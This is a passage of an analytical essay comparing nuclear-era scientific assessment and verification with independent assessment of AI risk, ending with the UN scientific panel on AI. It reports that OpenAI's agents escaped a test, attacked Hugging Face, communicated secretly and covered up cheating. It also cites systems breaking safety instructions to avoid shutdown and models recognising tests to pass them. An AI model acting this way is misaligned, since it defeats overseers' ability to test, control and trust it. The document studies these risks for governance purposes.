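Scientists from both sides had been meeting unofficially for almost thirty years by then. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Nine others signed, among them Joseph Rotblat, who had worked out the design of the Castle Bravo bomb from its fallout. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger as human beings, regardless of nationality. Twenty-two people from ten countries met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian village where the businessman Cyrus Eaton had offered to host them. Three were from the Soviet Union and one from China. The Pugwash conferences have continued since, and participants attend as individuals and talk in private.

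The Soviet participants needed official permission to travel and could not openly oppose their government. Their Western colleagues did not always know how close the Soviet participants were to power. An American physicist recalled in Physics Today (2013) that he and his colleagues had not realised in 1983 and 1984 that Velikhov was part of Gorbachev's "brain trust". Some Western critics have called scientists who campaigned for arms control unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) accept that Soviet-bloc governments tried to influence debates about arms control, but consider the effect on policy far from clear.

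They are also cautious about how much Pugwash achieved, because many records are still secret and informal conversations leave few traces. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. The historian Matthew Evangelista, whose book they regard as the most important on the subject, credits it with a role in preparing the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles.

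At a conference in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", that would record seismic events inside a country without foreign staff. The Soviet government took up the suggestion within months. Both governments were willing to discuss the idea, but the Soviets offered only three stations, as a replacement for inspections, while the Americans wanted at least seven, in addition to inspections.

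A Soviet delegate's dependence on his government could even be useful. According to *The paradox of state strength* (2009), an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing in the 1980s, but became less effective after 1989, although it was freer to campaign. One likely reason is that under the earlier system Velikhov needed to persuade only a few men, and he knew them. Someone in his position would be a good choice to carry a rival's evidence to people who could act on it, though not to assess his own government's weapons for the public.

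### Scientists and governments talk about AI

Western and Chinese scientists have held private meetings since October 2023, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both taken part. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. As at Pugwash, the Chinese participants include people from state universities, and the meetings' value depends partly on whether officials listen to the participants. The participants have no shared method of measuring how close a system is to crossing the red lines.

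The assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders that met at the Vatican in July 2026 was closer in spirit to the 1955 manifesto. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that participants warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over decisions about human survival, and urged leaders to halt both arms races. More than a dozen laureates signed a declaration in Rome on 16 July. Their prestige may draw attention to the warning, but a government that doubts the warning would need evidence it could check.

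After President Trump met President Xi Jinping that September, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

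Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up direct alerts about serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and their published accounts included that commitment.

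An incident channel is useful only if the country where something goes wrong chooses to report it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took more than a week to disclose its role. A government that first hears of such an attack from the victim may well suspect it was deliberate. A prompt and truthful message could prevent a dangerous mistake, but the recipient would want a way to confirm it.

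Sharing test methods is closer to joint assessment. Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety technology, which Hatz summarises, suggests starting with the simplest methods. A basic lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon is a fairly simple idea, and a rival's engineers can build their own once they have heard of it. Sharing more complex locks requires close cooperation and trust.

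By the same reasoning, American and Chinese researchers could easily share the format of an incident report, or the rule that testers should check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Sharing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would be much harder, since the questions might teach someone how to make one. Even simple standards would be worth agreeing on early. In 1959 the Soviet delegation could dismiss inconvenient data because the instrument differed slightly from the one in the 1958 report.

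### What could play the part of a seismic signal

Seismic waves were unusually good evidence for rivals to share. A large explosion always produces them, they cross borders, and other countries can record them with their own instruments. Scientists can also use them to estimate how powerful a bomb was without learning how to build it. No known signal from AI has all these advantages.

Large data centres are the nearest equivalent in AI to nuclear tests. Analysts can estimate how much electricity they use from satellite images of their buildings and cooling equipment. But as with seismic signals in 1958, analysts may detect a data centre without being able to identify what it is doing, because one that is training a dangerous model may look much like one that is answering customers' questions. Patterns in power use might help to tell them apart, as comparing two kinds of seismic wave helped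 to tell explosions from earthquakes, but analysts would first have to test this method on many data centres whose use is already known.

Models that companies publish or sell are easier to examine. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and an American government centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing China's cooperation. Chinese scientists cannot examine the leading American models as thoroughly, because their developers keep the weights secret. Neither government can use this method to learn about the other side's unreleased models.

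AI systems that escape control may also leave traces on computers abroad, but investigators may struggle to tell an escaped system from a deliberate attack.

The remaining possibility is to build monitoring into the hardware. Some researchers have proposed that AI chips keep tamper-resistant records of their work, which inspectors could compare with what a developer has declared. Such chips would resemble the black boxes proposed in 1962 for detecting nuclear tests. Each side would have to trust that the device recorded accurately and did not reveal commercial or military secrets.

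Negotiators would also need to choose thresholds carefully. European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations, so laboratories under the same limit could build systems with very different capabilities. In 1960 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts thought meant about 20 kilotons. That magnitude later turned out to mean about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site. A developer could also split its training among several smaller data centres, much as Latter imagined hiding a bomb in a cavern. Negotiators would then need to consider how much evasion would cost as much as whether it was possible in theory.

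In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), AI policy researcher Mauricio Baker studied how governments checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty need not be harder than checking those agreements was. Nuclear verification worked although it was incomplete. The first systems had serious gaps, and governments gave International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors wider powers after Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in 1991. Baker recommends developing ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing secrets, and starting with a partial system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to.

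The history of seismology supports the second recommendation. The scientists who met in Geneva from 1976 spent twenty years designing and testing a network for a treaty their governments were not ready to sign, and most of the technical work had been done by the time the politics changed. AI researchers may not have twenty years, but they could begin with a joint trial in which American and Chinese teams test the same open-weight model separately, publish their results and find out where they disagree before a treaty depends on such tests.

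## When the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI holds, and when it fails

How closely AI must resemble nuclear weapons for the comparison to be useful depends on what the comparison is meant to show. For example, AI has no counterpart to the seismic wave, but the history of test-ban seismology is still a good reason to develop shared measurements before diplomats need them.

### Four uses of a precedent

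A precedent can show that something is possible, support a general cause, warn of a failure or supply a model to copy.

The nuclear precedent needs to resemble AI least when it is used only to show that something is possible. In 1954, Japanese scientists used ash from a fishing boat to work out what the AEC would not tell them. That case refutes the claim that outsiders can never learn anything important about a secret technology, whether or not AI resembles a hydrogen bomb. But anyone who claims that outsiders could do the same with AI has to identify what evidence they could use instead of ash.

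An argument for a general cause, such as scientists' moral responsibility, needs only a broad similarity between nuclear weapons and AI. The Common Dreams essay on that responsibility compares today's AI executives with Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation. Kahn calculated that a nuclear war might kill 160 million Americans and still expected most survivors to lead normal and happy lives. The comparison is about an attitude to mass death, so it would work equally well if AI and nuclear weapons had nothing technical in common. For the same reason, it doesn't help anyone decide how to examine an AI model.

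A warning from nuclear history applies to AI only if the cause of the original failure is also present in AI development. The Castle Bravo test went wrong because its designers left a nuclear reaction out of their model. AI developers can also leave something important out of a test, so they have reason to take the warning seriously.

A precedent has to be most similar when it is used as a model to copy, because the model has to work in its new setting. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry. They might copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. It sends experienced staff from some plants to inspect others. Most of these companies sold electricity in separate territories, so they could admit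 faults to one another without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, so they would be much less willing to let a rival's staff inspect them.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the wider web for English-language works that combined terms such as "arms control" with "artificial intelligence", then followed their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in depth, or that made no recommendations.

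The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

1. The early development of a powerful technology, mostly the years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at international control.
2. International security and strategy, including races and deterrence.
3. International institutions and agreements.
4. Safety regulation within a country.

The works on domestic regulation are the most relevant to independent assessment, since several recommend a single outside body to audit developers. Many of them draw on nuclear power, which private companies run under a regulator in the United States. AI development resembles that arrangement more than it resembles the bomb programme.

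Supporters of the comparison point out that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could do enormous harm. They concede that AI is software, that companies lead its development, that it changes very fast and is hard to monitor, and that experts disagree about its dangers.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison has three uses that don't require nuclear weapons and AI to be closely similar. It supplies concepts for thinking about strategy, offers cautionary lessons, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Her selection is evidence that people use the comparison in these ways, but not that they are right to. A writer who concluded that nuclear history had nothing to teach about AI would probably have drawn no recommendations from it, and so would not be among the 43 she selected.

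Her examples suggest that a borrowed concept works only when the two cases are more alike than she allows. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that the other had weapons that would survive an attack, and this made both cautious. Some strategists now propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries deter each other from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to attack the computers it would need. This works only if each country notices in time that a rival is getting close. The Modern War Institute essay *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that neither side is likely to know when the threshold has been reached. If so, the borrowed concept could make a dangerous situation look stable.

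Another group in the review, Stafford and colleagues, adapted the concept to AI before using it, combining the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. They found that spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

The lesson to draw from the Baruch Plan depends on why it failed. One work in the review attributes the failure to the plan's unfairness to the Soviet Union and warns against equally one-sided proposals for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, think several causes were each enough to make it fail. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. A fairer plan might have failed too, so negotiators on AI can't assume that fairness will be enough.

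Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy turns out to be unsuitable for AI. But the reason for rejecting the policy comes from knowledge of AI. Even without reading about plutonium, anyone who knows how easily people copy software can see that it would be hard to guard in the same way.

Her third use of the comparison, making radical ideas discussable, does require very little similarity between nuclear weapons and AI. In 1946, governments seriously considered giving up control of atomic energy, so a similar proposal for AI is not absurd, though this precedent doesn't make it likely to succeed.

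For the comparison to hold, AI has to resemble nuclear weapons only in whatever made a particular episode turn out as it did, so Hatz is right that the two need not be alike in general. For independent assessment, premise 4 requires that limited similarity.

### Learning from a single history

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are in some ways a single observation, because one large shock could have changed how events turned out. They therefore advise paying more attention to how officials took in information and formed beliefs than to the outcome. They also had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American.

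A single success can still be informative if nobody chose it for being a success. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that outside scientists usually correct the builders of a technology, succeeding 80% of the time, or that they seldom do, succeeding 20% of the time. After one success, the odds become

new odds = old odds × P(success | usually) / P(success | seldom) = 1 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

On this evidence, the optimistic view is four times as likely as the other, unless a campaigner found the example by searching history for a success. Such a search would probably have turned one up under either view. The success would then be almost as likely under one view as the other, and would hardly change the odds. People who argue for independent assessment often mention Linus Pauling and the St. Louis baby tooth survey, but they seldom mention Ernest Sternglass, who was just as independent and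 badly wrong.

Ord suggests comparing countries as a partial remedy. By his count, all five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop a bomb, which he calls "something of a natural experiment". In one example relevant to assessment, the American programme did not realise for two years that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons. With slow ones, heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. British scientists, working separately, had found both the problem and the solution. They sent their report to Washington, where the head of the American programme, Lyman Briggs, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly over to find out why nobody had answered. The British team had caught a mistake that the Americans had missed, but the finding was of no use to the American programme until somebody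 there read the report.

Similar comparisons are harder to make for the hazards of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had no free scientific opposition, yet it stopped testing in the atmosphere under the same treaty as the United States. France and China could read the same published research on fallout, but they continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The American episodes are also not independent of one another, because Edward Teller and Hans Bethe took part in several of them and the same few agencies were involved throughout.

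Hindsight makes all this look clearer than it was. In the late 1950s, eminent American advisers warned of a dangerous Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but until then the people who doubted the lead could not prove they were right. Someone choosing between Geoffrey Hinton's and Yann LeCun's views of AI today is in much the same position as the government was then.

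### Who builds the technology and who understands it

Many of the differences that critics list matter for controlling a technology but hardly affect the assessment of its risks. For example, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. That matters for a treaty, but it doesn't affect whether a scientist can find out what a model does. Seven other conditions do affect risk assessment, starting with who builds the technology.

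States built nuclear weapons, whereas companies build most advanced AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. The paper describes this as an obstacle to controlling the spread of AI, but it is mostly an advantage for independent assessment. The Atomic Energy Commission assessed its own bombs and could use secrecy law against its critics. A government that does not build the models has less reason to hide their faults, and it can pass a law requiring companies to open their records.

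The advantage of private development shrinks if the government wants its country's companies to win. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A government in such a race has a stake in its companies' test results, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had a stake in its own test results. Private development therefore strengthens the case for independent assessment, as long as the assessors are also independent of the officials who promote AI.

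Good assessors are harder to find for AI because of where the experts work, which weakens the comparison in practice. After 1945 many bomb physicists returned to universities, which could afford the equipment to measure fallout but cannot now afford to build the newest AI models. The Federation of American Scientists puts spending on AI data centres at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project.

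In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as much more open than nuclear technology, which governments guarded closely. This difference has since narrowed. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. More outsiders understand the general methods of AI today than understood bomb design in 1950, but few know how the latest models were made.

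Companies also lack some of the knowledge that an assessment needs. At the federation's roundtable in February 2026, participants complained that officials do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers know too little about nuclear command to foresee how their systems might behave there. An assessor of AI in nuclear command would need both kinds of knowledge, and almost no employer has both.

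### What outsiders can measure and predict

After the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute essay, nothing equivalent is likely to reveal the first superintelligent AI. In a paper for the federation's roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes that even then, analysts disagreed about whether the samples came from a weapon or an accident. President Truman apparently still had doubts years later.

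Outsiders can study an AI system that the public uses. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, mention growing evidence of harm to ethnic minorities and to people in developing countries. But outsiders generally need the developer's permission to examine a model that has not been released or that a company uses only internally, whereas scientists could analyse fallout without permission from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The precedent is weakest here, but this difference is also a strong argument for giving assessors a legal right of access.

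Nuclear assessors could use physics to predict a great deal from a few measurements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for instance, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Panda notes that nobody can set a comparable figure for the computing power behind a dangerous AI system, because the data, training methods and design matter too. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, observes that researchers can predict a model's general performance from its scale with reasonable accuracy. They cannot tell from that prediction whether the model will follow instructions. Participants in the roundtable called models "spiky", meaning that they do some tasks very well and others unexpectedly badly, and that small changes in context can alter the results.

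Without a theory of AI behaviour, assessors can report what a model did in their tests but can say much less about what it will do elsewhere. This weakens the case for trusting any single assessment, including the developers' own, since they lack the theory too. It is a reason to have several teams test the same model in different ways, because each is likely to miss something. The contrast with nuclear weapons is easy to exaggerate, though. The designers of Castle Bravo made a serious mistake despite having known physics to work from, and scientists still can't use that physics to settle how much soot a burning city would send into the stratosphere.

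### Rapid change and many purposes

A finding about one AI model may not apply to its successor a few months later. Studies of nuclear fallout did not have this problem. Strontium-90 behaved the same way in 1963 as it had in 1954, so each year's measurements added to the last, even though the weapons themselves developed quickly. The first nuclear explosion came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and nine years after Hiroshima the United States tested a bomb a thousand times as powerful.

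Makrehchi concludes that AI governance must operate at "software speed". Rapid change favors assessors with continuing access over a committee that reports every few years. It also affects which historical comparisons are relevant. Hatz found that early works mostly studied the 1940s and later ones turned to treaties and regulators, and she suspects that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can publish.

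AI may change society more slowly than the technology itself improves. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread. If AI spreads as slowly, assessors might have time to measure its effects on jobs or politics even if they can't keep up with every new model.

AI's many uses are a problem for assessors. AI Frontiers favors relying on existing institutions, such as those that oversee medicines, aircraft and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero add that a nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, but no setting separates a harmless AI model from a harmful one. A model that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

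No single body could assess everything AI might do. A medicines regulator is better placed than a general AI agency to judge a program that diagnoses cancer, but its staff would not normally investigate whether the underlying model hides its abilities during tests or helps users write malicious software. AI's many uses therefore weaken the case for a single assessor, but not the case for independent assessment of hazards that come from the model itself and so affect every use of it.

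### Whether somebody has to show the harm first

Afina and Lewis made the strongest objection to the comparison in June 2023, writing for Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs. They found "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI". Hiroshima and Nagasaki, by contrast, had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do. They thought fear of a hypothetical catastrophe was distracting people from harms that AI was already causing, and that hasty controls could do further damage. Their objection weakens the argument from nuclear history, because anyone who starts from Hiroshima has already assumed that AI is comparably dangerous, when the assessors are supposed to find out whether it is.

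The outside scientists' main contributions, however, concerned harms that Hiroshima had not demonstrated. Nobody had seen fallout spread worldwide before the large tests of the 1950s, and a nuclear winter has never happened. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat*, an article summary from a Stanford research centre, argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war, because its disruptive effects are uncertain and spread through many connected systems. If so, assessments of AI risk will usually have to begin without proof. When a harm is disputed, there is more reason to investigate it but less reason to adopt any particular restriction. Afina and Lewis largely agree. They want experts to examine the larger dangers carefully as evidence arrives, and favour an international body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

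In 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test and attacked Hugging Face, so an AI system that escapes its operators' restrictions is no longer hypothetical. Sceptics dispute what the attack means. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but acknowledges that they communicated secretly, broke instructions and covered up cheating, and that software does not have to be self-aware to do terrible damage. Potential damage seems the right standard, because an assessor needs to know what a system may do and does not have to settle whether it wanted to.

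A break-in is far from a catastrophe, and experts remain divided. According to Heute's *400 KI-Forscher fordern strenge Regulierung*, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter calling for an international oversight body that would set safety standards and publish incidents. LeCun, who did not sign, saw failures by individual companies but no fundamental risk from AI. Henna Virkkunen, a European commissioner, thought the EU's AI Act already provided sufficient powers. Some would therefore still defend Afina and Lewis's statement about catastrophic risk, and Klyman and Piliero's observation that AI has not caused mass deaths still holds.

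### What the critics want instead

Most of these critics object to copying nuclear institutions, particularly the IAEA, but have few objections to outside assessment. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities. They propose, among other alternatives, an agreement like the one that limited dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet warships, which would include advance notice of large training runs. They also want governments to require rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before a developer releases an advanced system. But the companies would carry out these assessments, so the proposal would make assessment compulsory without settling whether it would be independent.

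RAND, the research organisation where Kahn once worked, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that none was a perfect analogue but each offered lessons. That conclusion is sensible, but it leaves readers to work out which lessons apply.

Participants in a Federation of American Scientists roundtable called the nuclear comparison "informative and incomplete", a cooler judgment than might be expected at an event funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Several argued that talk of a new Manhattan Project hides the fact that the American government is not the main builder of AI and can't manage it through central secrecy. They doubted that anyone could create a ready-made equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system, and saw testing as an area where government could improve its own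 ability.

The attack on Hugging Face, five months after the roundtable, made the participants' concern about testing look more urgent. Their points about private development and the immaturity of AI testing still hold. They also noted that no international mechanism for governing AI existed. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but it gives neither country a way to examine the other's models. War on the Rocks was still arguing in September 2026 that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

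### How people misremember the nuclear side

Both supporters and critics of the comparison often rely on a simplified nuclear history. Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who has written a book on the IAEA, objects to several parts of it in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. One is the common story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which she calls "too simple". It took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority, and several of the people involved doubted that anyone could prevent the bomb from spreading. The future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as the future of AI looks now.

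Critics of the comparison make similar mistakes. Afina and Lewis describe the danger of nuclear weapons as known and quantifiable from early on, and write that fewer than 100 could make the planet uninhabitable. Published climate models do not support that last claim. Under the disputed famine estimate for a war with 100 small weapons, most people would survive. Eighty years after Hiroshima, scientists are still measuring the nuclear risk that such critics say AI does not match.

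Klyman and Piliero's "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear technology are also less firm than they suggest. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose because governments disagreed about where the line was. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers drew it over years of negotiation. It may therefore be possible to draw a line in AI, even though none is obvious today.

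Röhrlich's account of the motives behind the IAEA is a warning for supporters of independent AI assessment. President Eisenhower presented his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which led to the agency, as a way to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons. He also wanted to make nuclear development respectable despite its dangers, turn public attention away from its military side and shape the new world order. Governments and companies that offer to assess AI may have similarly mixed motives. The nuclear negotiations produced safeguards that governments would accept, which were not always the most reliable ones available.

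## Scientific panels that review the evidence on AI risk

Governments have found it easier to agree on panels of scientists who weigh and summarise existing evidence about AI than on panels who test the systems themselves. A review panel needs no access to a developer's computers, so developers have little reason to resist it. It can tell a government which claims are well supported, much as Harold Lewis's group did for reactor safety in 1978. But Lewis's reviewers could read the whole study they were judging, whereas a panel on AI can read only what developers and outside researchers choose to publish.

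### How a review works and who can influence it

Governments or other sponsors first give the panel a mandate, which sets what it may study. Once the members are chosen, they divide up the subject, read the research and draft chapters, usually with help from paid staff. Other experts comment on the drafts. Depending on the panel, the members, a chair or the governments that asked for the review then decide whether the text is fit to publish.

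Sponsors can steer the result at each of these steps without asking anyone to write something false. They can leave a hazard out of the mandate or pick members whose opinions they already know. Staff who prepare material for busy volunteers influence which studies the volunteers read. Anyone who can block publication can demand milder wording in return for approving it. Members of a panel that needs its mandate renewed have to consider who might object to their findings.

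### The mandate and members of the UN AI Panel

In September 2024 a group of UN advisers proposed a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Governments promised later that month to create one. The UN General Assembly set out the panel's rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

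The panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must write one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but makes no recommendations, and it may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The resolution does not let the panel test models, and it does not require companies to answer the panel's questions.

The panel's mandate excludes military AI. A June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution described the resolution as focusing on non-military uses. By July, the draft limited the panel's own activities to the non-military domain, and the final resolution kept that wording. The panel therefore cannot assess AI in nuclear command, just as the National Academy's 1956 study of radiation left out nuclear war.

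More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel, according to TradeArabia. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

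The American government opposed the panel. The Inquirer reported that the American delegate complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and said the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The first complaint is fair, because one of the three bodies that screened the applicants, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, now coordinates the panel's secretariat. The second is weaker, because the panel has no authority over AI and is not even allowed to make recommendations.

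The General Assembly's resolution gave the panel no new money. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide staff from existing resources and invited donations. At the session that begins in September 2027, it may decide whether the panel continues. The panel's first full annual report is due the same year.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and had to report by July. Members formed seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and all members could read every group's drafts. They met for three days in Madrid in April. Ressa later said they had written the text in about a month and a half. They postponed wider consultation with outside experts until after the report, so this first report had less outside scrutiny than the 1983 nuclear winter paper, which about a hundred scientists had discussed before publication.

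The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

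The panel's findings on testing come closest to the argument for independent assessment. It found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and decide how much risk is too much. Government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. Outsiders run standard tests on medicines and aircraft, but the panel wrote that assurance of AI's safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

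Even an honest test has become harder to interpret. A model may have memorised the answers during training. It may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A pass is then almost five times as likely from a safe model. But if the dangerous model recognises the test three times in four, and always behaves well when it does, its chance of passing rises to

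0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80

The safe model is now only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as the unsafe one, so a pass is very weak evidence of safety. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for real models. The panel suggested looking inside models for signs of dishonesty, but noted that outsiders can do this with closed models only if developers give them deeper access.

The panel also listed questions it could not answer with confidence, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect employment, and how much it helps people outside governments make biological weapons. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may have to act before the evidence is available, because waiting for it could mean acting too late.

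Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, called the realities described in the report "independently verified". That is an overstatement, since the panel reviewed other people's findings and did not repeat their tests.

### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Researchers had long warned that loss of control needs three conditions: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. According to the panel's press release, all three were present in this case.

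The panel drew two lessons. The immediate one is that basic cybersecurity lapsed and safeguards are not improving as fast as AI's abilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, safeguards that work today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

The brief came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed its role, much faster than the IPCC could have managed. The panel published it unedited while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. But the panel had no power to demand OpenAI's records or question its staff, so it had no way of finding anything the published accounts of the attack left out.

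### What forty people can agree on

Ressa said at a United Nations press conference on 1 July that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She reasoned that forty people who must agree end up near the centre, so each claim is the minimum they all accept.

The report's own disclaimer contradicts her. It describes a "broad consensus" and states that no member is expected to endorse every point, so some members may find parts of the report too alarming. Suppose three scientists put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 10% and 50%. They could all sign a statement that the chance is at least 1%, which would be a floor. They might instead settle on "a serious risk", which the first scientist accepts as a compromise and the third considers far too weak. Readers of that phrase would not learn how widely the scientists disagreed or why.

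The panel had a procedure for dissent. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a transcript from June, Bengio explained that each member could refuse to approve the finished report. The report would then record the disagreement, but no single member could stop publication. Nobody refused. However, a member who disputed two paragraphs out of fifty pages was unlikely to reject the whole report. Dissent on individual findings would be easier to express and more useful to readers.

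### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not established its independence. They did not question the members' integrity, but said readers had no way to check it. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea of having one.

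They objected first that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts when they are nominated and throughout their term, but it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN to publish each member's interests, and they want a committee that can make members withdraw from a discussion. These safeguards are needed because four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

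In its report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from the technology sector. The report does not give the amounts or conditions of their contributions, or distinguish money from help in kind. The resolution calls for contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", but a list of names provides little transparency. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling donations, so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

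They also accused the panel of smoothing over disagreement, which its mandate requires it to document. This criticism is largely right, except on economics, where the report contrasts American studies, in which young workers in jobs exposed to AI lost ground, with Danish data that show almost no effect. The report contains no comparable account of where the panel's own members differ on loss of control.

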